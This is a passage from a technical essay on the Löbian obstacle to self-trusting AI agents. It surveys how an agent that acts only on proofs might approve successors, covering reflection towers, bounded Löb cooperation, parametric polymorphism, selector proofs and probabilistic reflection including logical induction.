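The post is right that an agent can use a logic without proving it sound. But this doesn't allow the first agent to build the successor, because its rule for acting still requires a proof of G before it builds anything.

### A core that never changes

The designer can relax that demand by including a line in the program such as "you may build any machine that runs exactly this program", which requires no theorem about T. A designer who trusted the first agent enough to switch it on has the same reason to trust an exact copy.

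Engineers can take the idea further with the division described earlier between an untrusted program that makes proposals and a small checker that verifies them. Here the untrusted program is a planner, which may change in any way while the checker stays fixed. Nobody has to prove anything about the new planner, so if people would build such machines this way anyway, the Löbian obstacle looks like a curiosity.

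The division works only if the designer decides in advance that planners may change freely. Suppose instead that the checker must also approve any change of planner, and that it requires a proof of G for the resulting system. The proof would have to establish that whatever the checker approves later is safe, which is line 3 of the warehouse argument. The checker would then reject even a planner's switch from its list-sorting method to a faster one that always gives the same result.

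The agent would accept the new sorting method under a milder test, which requires a proof that the change is no worse than leaving the system alone. T can prove that the two methods produce the same lists, and therefore that the new system opens the same boxes as the old one would have. T needn't prove that either system is safe. A commenter under *Naturalistic trust among AIs* similarly proposed that programs could cooperate when one can show that they behave alike. No mechanical method recognises every pair of equivalent programs, but a method that recognises some is enough. The commenter added that one has to assume faultless compilers and hardware in any case, since no program can certify the machine it runs on.

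Defenders of research on the obstacle reply that equivalence is too narrow for a machine meant to improve itself repeatedly. Nobody today could examine the design of its millionth version, which the 999,999th would have built on principles that the first designers didn't know. When the designers switch on the first version, they can only argue in general terms that each version builds safe successors because it changes itself only on the strength of a proof. The first version needs the same argument just as much, but T doesn't let it draw the conclusion.

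Sceptics from software verification find this too abstract. They prove things about particular programs, for example that a counter falls each time a loop repeats, so the loop must end. A machine that chooses its own changes can stick to ones that are easy to verify like this. The general undecidability of program behaviour doesn't prevent this, and the defenders don't claim it does, but they doubt that such detailed checks can work for a design the checker doesn't understand. The sceptics would like to see a realistic system that runs into the obstacle. So far the clear examples are toy models like the warehouse.

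The fixed core is a good answer as long as it stays fixed. The designer's confidence in T then takes the place of a proof, as it did when the designer first wrote the acting rule. But the fixed core doesn't help an agent that wants to replace the checker with one that accepts more proofs, by adding axioms or describing the world in new terms.

Another objection, from a commenter under *Naturalistic trust among AIs*, was that any real theorem prover has some small chance of error, which would undermine both the Löbian argument and the proposed solutions. The reply was that real reasoners do have to use probabilities and the problem might disappear for them, but that nobody had shown this. An AI studying another AI's source code would probably still use deduction for that. Someone else suggested that reasoners could pass on conclusions with probabilities attached and ask for a full proof at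 intervals, much as people do. Such checks would have exposed the thesis advisors, but they are less useful to an agent whose successor is already acting.

Fallenstein and Soares thought real agents were unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on formal proofs. They used proofs because they had no better formal model of abstract reasoning. An outside reviewer of MIRI's related work on proof software, quoted in a document on the website of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, found it "hard to predict how far these methods can go in a practical application". MIRI agreed with the reviewer's overview and added that Ramana Kumar's follow-on project had progressed slowly because of rough edges in HOL, the proof assistant it used.

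## Limited trust in future proofs that stays consistent

An agent that needs a proof before it hands over a task can't prove □P→P for the theory it shares with its successor, but a weaker belief about future proofs may be enough. Logicians worked out several such beliefs long before anyone thought of tiling agents. The warehouse and the bookmaker's machines are good tests of how useful each one is.

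### Adding one level at a time

The oldest method builds a tower of theories. Let PA₀ be PA, let PA₁ be PA₀ + Con(PA₀), and let each further level add the axiom that the level below it is consistent. PA^ω combines the axioms of all these levels. Turing studied towers like this in 1939, and Feferman did so in 1962 with reflection schemas in place of consistency sentences. If PA is sound, so is every level. Löb's theorem doesn't refute the new axioms, because each one is about a theory that doesn't include that axiom.

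An agent that uses PA^ω can sell a ticket on every machine in the bookmaker's series, because PA^ω has the axiom Con(PAₙ) for each n. Artemov (2026) points out in *Provability of Consistency* that any single proof in PA^ω uses finitely many axioms and so belongs to some level PAₙ, whose consistency is another axiom of PA^ω. But the single statement that every level is consistent is equivalent to Con(PA^ω), which PA^ω doesn't prove, so the agent won't sell a ticket on a machine that searches PA^ω itself.

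The designer can add Con(PA^ω) and continue to higher levels. From here on, the result depends on which program lists the axioms of the level below, and Turing showed how much. Take any true Π1 sentence "for every y, C(y)", and let a program list a theory U as follows.

1. List the axioms of PA.
2. Check C(0), C(1), C(2) and so on. After each successful check, add the next consistency sentence of the tower.
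3. If a check fails, add Con(U), where U is the theory that this same program lists.

No check fails, so U is PA^ω. The next level up, U + Con(U), proves "for every y, C(y)" in a few lines, by contradiction. If a check failed, U would contain Con(U), so by Gödel's second theorem U would be inconsistent, contradicting Con(U).

So for any true Π1 sentence, some sound tower proves it one step above the first infinite level. This is of limited help to an agent, which can recognise the program as harmless only if it already knows that no check will fail. Feferman's towers prove every true sentence of arithmetic, but with the same limitation. Each system still trusts only those below it, as in the descending chain of successors.

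### Trusting a part of one's own theory

PA already contains a tower of this kind. Restricting induction to formulas with at most n alternating blocks of "for some" and "for every" gives a theory called IΣₙ, which has finitely many axioms when n is at least 1. Together, these theories make up PA. By Mostowski's result, mentioned earlier, for each n, PA proves that IΣₙ is consistent.

The proof gets around Tarski's theorem by limiting complexity. For each n, PA can define a truth predicate Trₙ for sentences up to complexity n. PA proves that Trₙ behaves as truth should with "and", "not" and the quantifiers, that Trₙ applies to a sentence of this complexity exactly when the sentence holds, and that the axioms up to this complexity satisfy it. Induction on the length of a proof then shows that every line satisfies Trₙ, and 0=1 doesn't. (A proof may pass through formulas more complicated than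 its axioms and its conclusion. Logicians first remove such detours by a procedure called cut elimination.)

An agent that uses PA can trust a successor that uses IΣ₅. This is consistent with Löb's theorem because the argument for trusting the successor requires more induction than IΣ₅ has.

However, the first agent has to fix the number in advance. In a mailing-list exchange, *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"* (2019), Riki Heck notes that PA proves "for every n, PA proves Con(IΣₙ)" but, if PA is consistent, doesn't prove "for every n, Con(IΣₙ)". An agent that let its successor use as much induction as the work required would need the second sentence, which is equivalent to Con(PA).

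### Trusting short proofs

Every real agent has a limit on the length of its proofs, so it seems natural to limit trust in the same way. Checking every candidate proof of up to N characters for a contradiction takes exponentially long, but Pavel Pudlák showed in the 1980s that theories like PA can rule out a contradiction of that length in themselves with a proof whose length is only some power of N. He also proved that the length must grow at least as fast as some smaller power of N. So an agent can vouch for a successor with a somewhat larger search limit than its own, but vouching for one with a vastly larger limit would take a very long proof.

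It would be better to have a single theorem for all limits at once. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* shows where this fails. Write □ₖP for "P has a proof of at most k characters", and let p(k) be a claim that may mention the limit k. Suppose T proves

for every k, □_f(k) p(k) → p(k),

where f(k) is the length up to which the agent trusts proofs of p(k). Then T proves p(k) outright for every k above some threshold. The theorem requires f(k) to grow fast enough. If turning a proof into its code lengthens it by no more than a constant factor, which Critch thinks realistic for practical theorem provers, then anything that grows faster than the logarithm of k will do.

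The argument follows Löb's, with a limit on proof length at each step. The self-referential sentence becomes "if this sentence has a proof of at most g(k) characters, then p(k)", where g(k) grows faster than the logarithm of k but much more slowly than f(k).

1. Suppose the self-referential sentence has a proof within g(k) characters. T can prove that this proof exists, and the two together give a proof of p(k). For large k it fits into f(k) characters, so the agent's trust applies and p(k) follows.
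2. This shows that the self-referential sentence is true for all large k. T has proved it for all of them in one proof of fixed length.
3. To get the sentence for one particular k, T adds a line containing that number. In binary notation this takes about log k characters, which fits into g(k) for large k.
4. The sentence therefore has a proof within g(k) characters, and p(k) follows by line 1.

Trust stays consistent if it is limited to proofs below a constant length. For example, a proof of at most 1,000 characters can't contain the digits of a very large k, so it can't prove p(k) for that k, and T can handle the finitely many smaller cases one by one.

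Bounded Löb can also help agents cooperate. Critch considers two programs that read each other's code and then play a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof, within its limit, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots cooperate if their limits are large enough, though they might seem bound to wait for each other until both searches run out. Critch reports that every one of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he asked got the answer wrong at first. FairBot's program makes "if it is provable that they cooperate, they cooperate" true, and bounded Löb then gives a proof that they cooperate. They also cooperate when their programs differ, unlike earlier designs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves.

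FairBots make their own cooperation happen by acting on a proof of it. Nothing similar helps at the warehouse, because a proof that box 7 is safe has no effect on what is in the box.

### The same design in every generation

In 2013 Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Fallenstein looked for constructions in which a sequence of agents never runs out of trust. One is Fallenstein's infinite descending sequence of theories T₀, T₁, T₂, …, each of which proves that the next is consistent. It makes use of ZFC, a standard set theory much stronger than PA. Tₙ is PA plus this axiom:

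If x codes the first proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then PAₓ₋ₙ is consistent.

Here PAₓ₋ₙ is a level of the tower over PA. Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent by considering two cases.

1. ZFC is consistent. ZFC proves that every finite level of the tower over PA is consistent, so it proves the axiom of Tₙ₊₁. Then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent too.
2. ZFC is inconsistent, and x codes the first contradiction. Tₙ can check that x is greater than n. By Tₙ's axiom, PAₓ₋ₙ is consistent. One of its axioms is that the level below it is consistent, which is all that the axiom of Tₙ₊₁ requires. So Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

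If ZFC is consistent, no such x exists and the axioms are trivially true because their condition never holds. But PA can't rule out a nonstandard x, and counting down from such an x never reaches zero in a standard number of steps. *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis* (2018) uses much the same method to get a descending sequence for a stronger kind of trust, by iterating a reflection principle up to a nonstandard number.

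The theories in Fallenstein's sequence still get weaker, even though the sequence never ends, and each agent can verify only one hand-over at a time. Suppose PA could prove in a single theorem that every theory in the sequence proves the next one consistent, and let V be the sentence "some theory in the sequence is consistent". Any consistent theory in the sequence would prove V, because it proves that its successor is consistent. Since that theory also contains PA, PA + V would be consistent too. PA + V could carry out this argument and prove its own consistency, so it would be inconsistent. PA would then refute V, which is true. The same argument shows that PA can't prove such a theorem about any sequence of this kind whose theories contain PA.

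Parametric polymorphism allows every generation to use exactly the same theory. Its name comes from programming, where it describes code that works for any type of data. The theory, called T_κ here, adds to PA a constant κ for some unspecified number. For every formula φ it also has the axiom:

If κ > 0 and T_κ proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

"T_κ proves" refers to the whole theory, including these axioms. Even so, the theory is sound whatever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the new axioms are vacuously true, so all the theorems hold for 0. If κ is 1, the axioms require only that the theorems hold for 0, which follows from the previous case. The same reasoning covers each larger number in turn. Löb's theorem doesn't apply because the axiom goes from a proof of φ(κ) to φ(κ − 1), rather than to φ(κ) itself.

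At the warehouse, every agent now takes an action only if T_κ proves that nobody will open a lethal box in the next κ steps. The first agent can approve a successor that follows the same rule.

1. Building the successor takes one step and opens no box.
2. The successor will act only if T_κ proves that its action is safe for κ steps.
3. If κ > 0, the axiom says that the successor's action is safe for κ − 1 steps.
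4. Together with the step spent building, that makes κ steps. (If κ = 0, there is nothing to show.)

The theorem is true for every value of κ, so the warehouse is safe forever. This solves the problem as Yudkowsky and Herreshoff posed it, at least for goals of this kind.

However, T_κ proves nothing new about ordinary arithmetic. If a theorem doesn't mention κ, replacing κ with 0 throughout its proof makes the new axioms trivial and leaves a proof in PA. So the agent still can't prove Con(PA), and it earns no nickel from the bookmaker's first machine.

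The goal also has to suit the countdown. "Someone will open the nickel box within κ steps" is false for κ = 0 unless the box is already open, so no agent can justify leaving that job to a successor. This limit may be useful, because an agent that could trust its successors to open the box *eventually* might leave the job to them. Each successor could do the same for the same reason, and the box would stay shut forever. Yudkowsky calls this the procrastination paradox.

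### Acting on what is assertible

Nik Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) responds to the Löbian obstacle by changing what the agent has to establish. It adds a predicate for sentences that are *assertible*, meaning they have a perfect rational justification. Five axioms govern the predicate, which also applies to sentences that contain it. The system can prove that whatever it proves is assertible. Löb's theorem doesn't rule this out, because the system proves "if P is provable, then P is assertible", whereas the reflection schema says "if P is provable, then P".

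Weaver has to leave out release, the paper's name for the step from "P is assertible" to P. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence W equivalent to "W is not assertible", and release would then lead to a contradiction.

1. If W is assertible, then W holds, so W is not assertible.
2. So W is not assertible.
3. That is what W says, so the system has proved W.
4. Whatever the system proves is assertible, so W is assertible.

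The law "A or not A" would make the system paradoxical too, so Weaver does without it when reasoning about assertibility.

The first agent can now prove that if its successor opens box n, it is assertible that box n is safe. If the agent's rule for acting requires only this, it may build the successor. But without release, the agent can't prove that the box *is* safe. A designer who believes the system is sound can supply the missing step, as the designer could for T.

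Weaver expects the objection that assertibility is meaningless or too vague to analyse, and says the best answer is to present a formal treatment of it. The axioms show that one can reason precisely about assertibility, but they don't give the agent a reason to stake its life on it.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* also interprets the box as knowledge. Its agents have only true knowledge, but they don't always know whether they know something. One of the conditions behind Löb's theorem therefore fails, and an agent can consistently accept that whatever it knows is true. This may describe people quite well. This reading doesn't help with the successor, whose boxes open when a program finds a proof in T, because the derivability conditions hold for provability in T.

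### An arithmetic that can vouch for itself

The logician Dan Willard kept provability and weakened the arithmetic. Each of his theories has an axiom to the effect that the whole theory, including that axiom, is consistent. In PA, such an axiom would be Koskensilta's sentence A, which PA refutes.

Willard's theories avoid Gödel's second incompleteness theorem because they can't prove that every pair of numbers has a product. The theorem depends on the third derivability condition, □P→□□P, and a proof of □P has a much larger code than the proof of P that it describes. A theory that can't prove that such large numbers exist can't establish this condition in general.

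An agent with such a theory can work out that 12 × 12 = 144, but it can't prove the many general theorems that rely on every two numbers having a product. In the versions that do prove that every two numbers have a sum, the axiom covers only a restricted style of proof, in which the agent can't freely use earlier results as lemmas. Willard (2011), in *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results*, also derives a reflection principle for certain simple sentences, but it only lets the agent go from a proof of a sentence to a translated version of that sentence.

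Willard concedes that the axiom is "less than ideal" because it gives the theory what is essentially a one-line proof of its own consistency. An inconsistent theory could include the same proof. The evidence that these theories are consistent comes from Willard's proofs in stronger mathematics. The designer can therefore trust the axiom because of those proofs, while the agent has only the axiom itself. Willard claims only that such theories are compatible with "at least an instinctive faith" in their own consistency.

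Even very weak theories can't go much further. Chao and Seraji (2016), in *Gödel's second incompleteness theorem for Σ_n-definable theories*, prove that a theory can't prove its own Σ1-soundness (also called 1-consistency) if it is Σ1-sound and a machine can list its theorems. Willard's agent may believe that its theory will never contradict itself, but it can't prove that whenever its theory proves that a bell will ring, the bell will ring.

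### Consistency, one proof at a time

Sergei Artemov claims that no such sacrifice is necessary, because PA already proves its own consistency if one states it properly. By "PA is consistent", people mean that no actual finite list of formulas is a proof of 0=1. Con(PA) also covers the nonstandard "proofs" described earlier. Artemov (2025), in *Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency*, therefore replaces the single sentence with a scheme of separate cases:

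0 does not code a proof of 0=1, 1 does not code a proof of 0=1, 2 does not code a proof of 0=1, …

PA proves each case by calculation, so adding the whole scheme to PA changes nothing, whereas adding Con(PA) makes PA stronger.

Artemov asks for a *selector proof*, which is more than a separate proof of each case. It consists of a program s and a proof in PA that, for every x, s(x) codes a PA proof of case x. *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024) explains why the program has to be explicit. One can get an actual proof of each case from "for every x, case x is provable" only by assuming that PA is 1-consistent. Given s, one can run it on any number and check that the output codes a proof of that case.

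Artemov builds s from the truth predicates Trₙ. Given a proof in PA, s finds a bound n on the complexity of its formulas and writes out the argument that every line satisfies Trₙ and 0=1 doesn't. PA proves that s always succeeds. As with Mostowski's result, no finite part of PA contains all the arguments that s produces. Artemov concludes that Gödel's theorem rules out only "compact" consistency proofs, whose cases all fit into one finite part. PA could combine such cases into a proof of Con(PA), because it proves that whatever that finite part proves is true.

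An early version of the proposal counted a scheme as finitarily provable if each of its instances is. In the 2019 mailing-list thread *Provability of Consistency*, Timothy Chow objected that if anyone proved Goldbach's conjecture by any means, it would then count as finitarily provable, since each instance is a finite calculation. Requiring PA to verify the selector answers this objection. Heck granted this for the ternary Goldbach conjecture (every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes), whose truth gives no reason to think that PA proves that PA proves every instance.

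Heck's own objection is harder to answer. For any T that contains a minimal arithmetic, even the weak theory IΣ₁ proves "for every n, T proves that n does not code a proof of 0=1". This holds because T is either inconsistent and proves everything, or consistent and can check n. The argument also works if T is PA with 0=1 as an extra axiom. Artemov replied that Heck had misunderstood, since his paper had discussed that notion of consistency only to reject it. Heck (2019) answered that Artemov had rejected it only because it relied on PA's soundness, which Heck's argument doesn't assume.

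The difficulty remains even if we require an explicit program. Artemov's latest paper describes a selector that first tests whether x codes a proof of 0=1. If it does, the selector derives case x from the contradiction. Otherwise, it writes out the check that x doesn't code such a proof. PA verifies this selector too, but Artemov excludes it because it isn't based on a genuine mathematical proof of consistency. He adds that Gödel's side also relies on such judgments, because PA proves some contrived formulas that look like Con(PA). This is a fair reply about what "consistency" means, but it doesn't support his further claim that trust in PA comes down to checking one finite certificate, because a contrived certificate passes the check even for an inconsistent theory.

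The slides *serial discussion* accept Artemov's mathematics but deny that he has proved consistency within PA. PA proves that, for every n, s(n) codes a proof of case n. To conclude that no n codes a proof of 0=1, one has to trust all of those proofs at once, which takes reflection. Defining consistency as the scheme itself extends PA with a new kind of statement and a new kind of proof. Another mailing-list message, *Forward: Provability of Consistency*, calls the scheme view tenable but not new, and rejects any suggestion that Gödel's theorem isn't about real, finite proofs.

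In the bookmaker's offer, the seller of a ticket loses a hundred nickels if *any* proof of 0=1 turns up. An agent that uses PA and has Artemov's selector s can show that each proof the machine produces isn't a proof of a contradiction, but it can't prove that selling is better, because the payoff depends on all the proofs together. Artemov says that his result removes a perceived barrier to self-verifying theorem provers and AI. He is right about proofs that already exist, though checking them was never the difficulty. His claim doesn't extend to a successor's future proofs, because the agent has to approve them together before it can run s on any of them.

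*Properties of Selector Proofs* (Gadsby, 2025) treats selector proofs as a technical tool. It reports that Taishi Kurahashi and Morgan Sinclaire independently found that PA can't selector-prove the consistency of PA + Con(PA). PA can selector-prove the consistency of some slightly stronger theories, such as PA with a weakened consistency statement called slow consistency. So even in Artemov's sense, an agent that reasons in PA can't prove the consistency of a successor whose system adds Con(PA).

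### A theory that does not recognise its own axioms

Some theories prove their own soundness. In *A classification of incompleteness statements*, Towsner and Walsh (2024) classified when this is possible in second-order arithmetic, whose sentences can be about sets of numbers as well as numbers. A Σ¹₁ sentence has the form "some set has this arithmetical property", and a Π¹₁ sentence has the form "every set has this arithmetical property". Towsner and Walsh ask whether a sufficiently strong theory can prove its own soundness for one of these types of sentence. There are eight cases, because the formula that defines the theory's axioms, the sentences for which the theory really is sound, and the sentences for which it would prove its own soundness can each be Σ¹₁ or Π¹₁.

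In two of them no theory can do it. If a Σ¹₁ formula defines the axioms and the theory is Π¹₁-sound, it doesn't prove its own Π¹₁-soundness, and the same holds with Σ and Π exchanged. In the other six, suitable theories exist. The simplest begin with a sound theory U and define T like this:

A sentence is an axiom of T if it is an axiom of U and U is sound.

Here, "sound" means sound for the chosen type of sentence. U is sound, so T has exactly U's axioms. T proves its own soundness by cases. If U is sound, T is the same theory as U, so it is sound. If U isn't sound, T has no axioms and proves only logical truths, so it is also sound.

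This is sound self-trust in an arbitrarily strong theory, but an agent can't use it. A machine can't apply the definition of T because it would first have to determine whether U is sound. In practice, the agent would run a prover with U's axioms, and T doesn't prove that *this* prover is sound.

In *On some generalizations of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem*, Suzuki and Yokoyama (2026) extend the two impossible cases to all higher levels of complexity and to first-order arithmetic. Their short proof, which they credit to a referee, assumes that T's axioms have a definition of one type and that T is sound for sentences of the opposite type.

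1. Suppose T proves its own soundness for that opposite type. The proof uses only finitely many axioms, including enough arithmetic.
2. Add to these axioms the true sentences "this is an axiom of T", one for each of them. Call the result S. Because T is sound in the required sense, S is consistent.
3. Reason in S. If S were inconsistent, the axioms from line 1 would prove that at least one of them is not an axiom of T. T would prove this too, and since T is sound, it would be true. But S says that all of them are axioms of T.
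4. So S proves its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem forbids for a consistent S.

The proof depends on line 2, where S proves that the axioms it uses are axioms of T. Theories that escape the argument fail to prove this. Towsner and Walsh show that, in two of the six possible cases, this failure is unavoidable if the theory is strong enough. Such a theory proves some sentence A and also proves that A isn't one of its axioms. Adding A to the definition of the axioms doesn't change what the theory proves, but under the new definition the theory proves that it is *not* sound.

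*An incompleteness theorem via ordinal analysis* (Walsh, 2021) had already proved one of the two impossible cases without any self-reference, so the limit in that case doesn't depend on the self-referential sentences in the usual proofs. The paper uses ordinal analysis, which measures a theory's strength with infinite orderings. If T is a theory that an agent can run, a machine can recognise its axioms line by line. T can then verify that each axiom is its own, so it can't escape the limit by having an unrecognisable list of axioms.

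## Trust in degrees: believing that one's future conclusions are probably right

All the forms of self-trust so far consist of axioms or theorems, which an agent either has or lacks. People who rely on their own reasoning seldom claim more than that their conclusions are usually right, and they could give a rough probability if pressed. Suppose an agent is 99 per cent sure that its theory T is consistent, and the bookmaker offers it one nickel for a ticket that pays a hundred nickels if T is inconsistent. If the agent sells, it breaks even on average. If it is 99.9 per cent sure, it expects to gain nine tenths of a nickel, so it sells.

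Löb's theorem doesn't stop an agent from believing that its future conclusions are probably right, because the theorem limits only what the agent's proof system T proves. If T is sound, T + Con(T) and T + ¬Con(T) are both consistent, so the agent can assign 99.9 per cent probability to Con(T) and 0.1 per cent to ¬Con(T) without breaking any law of probability. It can be equally confident in the whole reflection schema for T. Unlike an agent with Con(T) as an axiom, it can also lower its confidence in Con(T) when doubts about T arise.

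However, this is confidence in T. An agent with probabilities acts on whatever it finds probable enough, not only on T's theorems. It therefore also needs an opinion about its own probabilities, which reintroduces self-reference.

### Certain of being right when certain

Let Pr(φ) be the agent's probability of the sentence φ, and suppose T's language contains a symbol for Pr. We can then read □φ as "the agent is certain of φ", that is, Pr(φ) = 1. Full calibration about certain beliefs would mean that, for every φ, the agent is certain of □φ→φ, meaning that if the agent is certain of φ, then φ is true.

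Löb's argument needs only the three derivability conditions, and an agent that knows exactly which sentences it is certain of meets all three. When it is certain of something, it is certain that it is certain (D1), and it knows this about itself (D3). By the laws of probability, if it is certain of "φ" and of "if φ, then ψ", it is also certain of "ψ", and it knows this too (D2). So if it is fully calibrated, it is certain of every sentence, including 2+2=5.

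Even without assuming calibration, the agent runs into trouble if it knows that its probabilities obey the usual laws.

1. The agent is certain that Pr(0=1) = 0.
2. So it is certain that it isn't certain of 0=1.
3. This is equivalent to □(0=1) → 0=1, so by Löb's theorem the agent is certain of 0=1.

Some assumption has to be dropped, and the best candidate is that the agent knows its own probabilities exactly. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that Löb's theorem fails for probabilistic reasoning. Armstrong went through Löb's proof with probabilities slightly below 1 and found that it no longer works if introspection has a small margin of error. For example, if Pr(φ) ≥ 96%, the agent may conclude that Pr(φ) is at least 95.9%, or 95.99%, but not that it is at least 96%.

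Suppose T proves "if Pr(φ) ≥ 90%, then φ". The diagonal lemma gives a sentence L equivalent to "if Pr(L) ≥ 95%, then φ".

1. Suppose Pr(L) ≥ 96%. Then the agent is at least 96% sure that if Pr(L) ≥ 95%, then φ.
2. By introspection, with a margin to spare, it is practically certain that Pr(L) ≥ 95%.
3. So Pr(φ) is close to 96% at least. That is more than 90%, and φ follows.
4. T has therefore proved "if Pr(L) ≥ 96%, then φ".

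At this point Löb's proof would conclude L. But L applies to probabilities from 95% up, and the argument doesn't cover those between 95% and 96%. One can repeat it with 95.001% in place of 96%, but not with 95% itself, because line 2 depends on a margin above 95%.

The gap can't be closed by a cleverer proof, because the probabilistic version of the theorem is false. Suppose φ is 0=1. T proves that Pr(0=1) = 0, so it also proves "if Pr(0=1) ≥ 95%, then 0=1", since the condition is false. But T doesn't prove 0=1. The agent can therefore know that it will never be 95 per cent sure of a contradiction, whereas an agent that relies on proofs can't know that it will never prove one.

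### Knowing one's probabilities to any precision

All this assumes that probabilities with such introspection exist. Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz proved in 2013 that they do. Their reflection principle covers every sentence φ, including sentences about Pr, and all fractions a and b:

if a < Pr(φ) < b, then Pr("a < Pr(φ) < b") = 1.

An agent that gives φ a probability of 0.7 is certain that this probability lies between 0.69999 and 0.70001, but need not be certain that it is exactly 0.7. One author compared this with programming, where nobody relies on exact comparisons between decimal numbers.

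Yudkowsky's announcement of the result, *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, uses the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%". Call it G.

1. If Pr(G) were below 0.3, the agent would be certain of this by the reflection principle. It would then be certain of G, so Pr(G) would be 1.
2. If Pr(G) were above 0.3, the agent would be certain of that, and so certain that G is false. Pr(G) would be 0.
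3. So Pr(G) is exactly 0.3.

An agent that knew this exact value would conclude that G is false, and the contradiction would return. Instead, the agent is 30 per cent sure that G's probability is very slightly under 0.3 and 70 per cent sure that it isn't. It can still say that the probability is between 0.2999 and 0.30001.

The same reasoning shows that certainty remains a special case. Let L now be the sentence "Pr(L) is less than 1". If Pr(L) were less than 1, the agent would be certain of L, so Pr(L) must be 1. The agent is then certain that L is true even though L is false. The agent's belief about L is wrong by less than any positive fraction, but the principle "whatever I am certain of is true" still fails.

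Henkin's sentence, which is equivalent to its own provability and therefore provable, also has a probabilistic counterpart, "my probability of this sentence is above one half". The reflection principle permits this sentence to have probability 1, but also permits 0. *Meditations on Löb's theorem and probabilistic logic* began as an attempt to settle such sentences with a probabilistic Löb theorem.

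### Why such probabilities exist

The proof looks for an assignment of probabilities that describes itself correctly.

1. Take all assignments that obey the laws of probability and give T's axioms probability 1. Mixing two of them in any proportion gives another one, and so does taking a limit.
2. For each assignment A, let F(A) be the set of assignments that are certain of every true statement "A gives φ a probability strictly between a and b".
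3. F(A) is never empty. T's axioms don't mention Pr, so one can take any model of T and let Pr stand for A in it.
4. Mixing two members of F(A) gives another member, because both are certain of the same statements.
5. Suppose that assignments A₁, A₂, … approach A, and that members B₁, B₂, … of F(A₁), F(A₂), … approach B. Then B belongs to F(A). If A gives φ a probability strictly between a and b, so do all the later Aₙ. The later Bₙ are therefore certain of this statement, and so is B.
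6. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem says that under these conditions some assignment A belongs to F(A). This A is certain of every such truth about itself, as the reflection principle requires.

Line 5 gives the reason the principle is not exact. The probabilities 0.71, 0.701, 0.7001 and so on approach 0.7, but none of them equals 0.7, so assignments that describe each of them correctly might never include the exact value of the limit.

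A reader noticed that the first draft stated the theorem only for sentences that don't mention Pr. That version is trivial, because an assignment using only 0 and 1 would satisfy it. The proof already covered the other sentences, and the authors corrected the statement.

The fixed-point theorem guarantees that a suitable assignment exists but doesn't provide a way to compute it. Yudkowsky listed this as one of two gaps. The other was that nobody had yet shown how an agent could use the result to approve a change to itself.

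An example from the comments shows why that matters. Let G now be "Pr(G) is less than 10%", so that Pr(G) = 0.1. Box A yields ten nickels if G is false and nothing if it is true, while box B always yields five. A has a 90 per cent chance of yielding ten nickels, so it seems to be worth nine. But suppose the agent is certain that it will take B, and judges each box by what it expects *given* that it takes that box. The reflection principle allows it to believe that its probability of taking A is smaller than any positive fraction but not zero, and that G is more likely than not if it does take A. A then looks worse than B, so the agent takes B, as it expected to, and gets five nickels when it could have had ten. Another commenter, who had run into similar trouble, thought the principle too weak for such agents, since it need not hold once they suppose an action that they won't take.

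More fundamentally, this Pr is of little use for trusting future conclusions because it already assigns a probability to every sentence. The agent knows each of these probabilities almost exactly, so it has nothing left to find out later.

### A market in sentences

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that revises its probabilities every day while a theorem prover slowly lists T's theorems. The algorithm treats its probability for φ on day n as the price of a share that pays a dollar if φ is true. A trader exploits this market if its possible profits grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded, where "possible" means compatible with what the prover has listed so far. The algorithm guarantees that no trader whose strategy a program can compute in polynomial time (roughly, without the work growing too fast as the days go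 by) ever exploits the market. If the algorithm kept overlooking a pattern that such a program could detect, a trader could exploit the market, so the algorithm learns the pattern, often long before the prover gets to the individual cases.

The agent must set its prices and the traders must respond to them on the same day, so the prices and the orders depend on each other. The algorithm handles this with Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a relative of Kakutani's, but it needs only an approximate fixed point, which it can find by trial and error. This works because traders' orders must vary continuously with prices. If a trader could buy "this sentence costs less than 50 cents today" at any price below 50 cents and sell it at any other price, there would be no stable price. If each day brings a new version of the sentence with 30 cents in place of 50, the price approaches 30 cents, and eventually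 no efficient trader can predict whether the day's price will be below 30 cents.

The result on self-trust comes in two steps. First, the agent's current probability of a sentence is approximately what it expects its probability to be on any given later day. It never thinks "this looks unlikely now, but tomorrow I'll find it likely". Second, its later opinion counts as evidence. Very roughly,

Pr_now(φ, given that Pr_later(φ) > p) is at least about p.

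Suppose the agent can't tell today whether C is better than D. On the assumption that next week it will be more than 95 per cent sure that C is better, it now considers this at least 95 per cent likely. If it used proofs instead of probabilities, the corresponding assurance would already have settled whether C is better than D.

The agent ought to make an exception to the rough version. Let φ be "next week the agent will give this sentence a probability below 50%". If the agent learns that next week's probability will be 50% or more, it can conclude that φ is false, so it would be a mistake to trust its future self. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore replace the sharp condition "greater than p" with one that takes effect gradually around p. The agent then answers roughly 50% if told that next week's probability will be extremely close to 50%, but answers that φ is very unlikely if told that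 it will be exactly 50%.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter paper by the same group (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), sums this up by saying that logical inductors "place strong trust in their own reasoning process". This is true in the long run, but the theorems concern infinite sequences of sentences, with errors that shrink as the days go by, and there is no computable bound on how fast they shrink. If the agent's opinions on the first million days were replaced with nonsense, it would still be a logical inductor. So an agent that meets its boxes next week can't count on having learned to trust itself by then.

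### What the market believes about consistency

For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the agent's probability on day n that T has no proof of a contradiction with at most f(n) symbols approaches 1 as n grows. If the bookmaker's machine stops at such a deadline, the agent will eventually sell the ticket with little doubt that this is safe, long before it could do the search itself.

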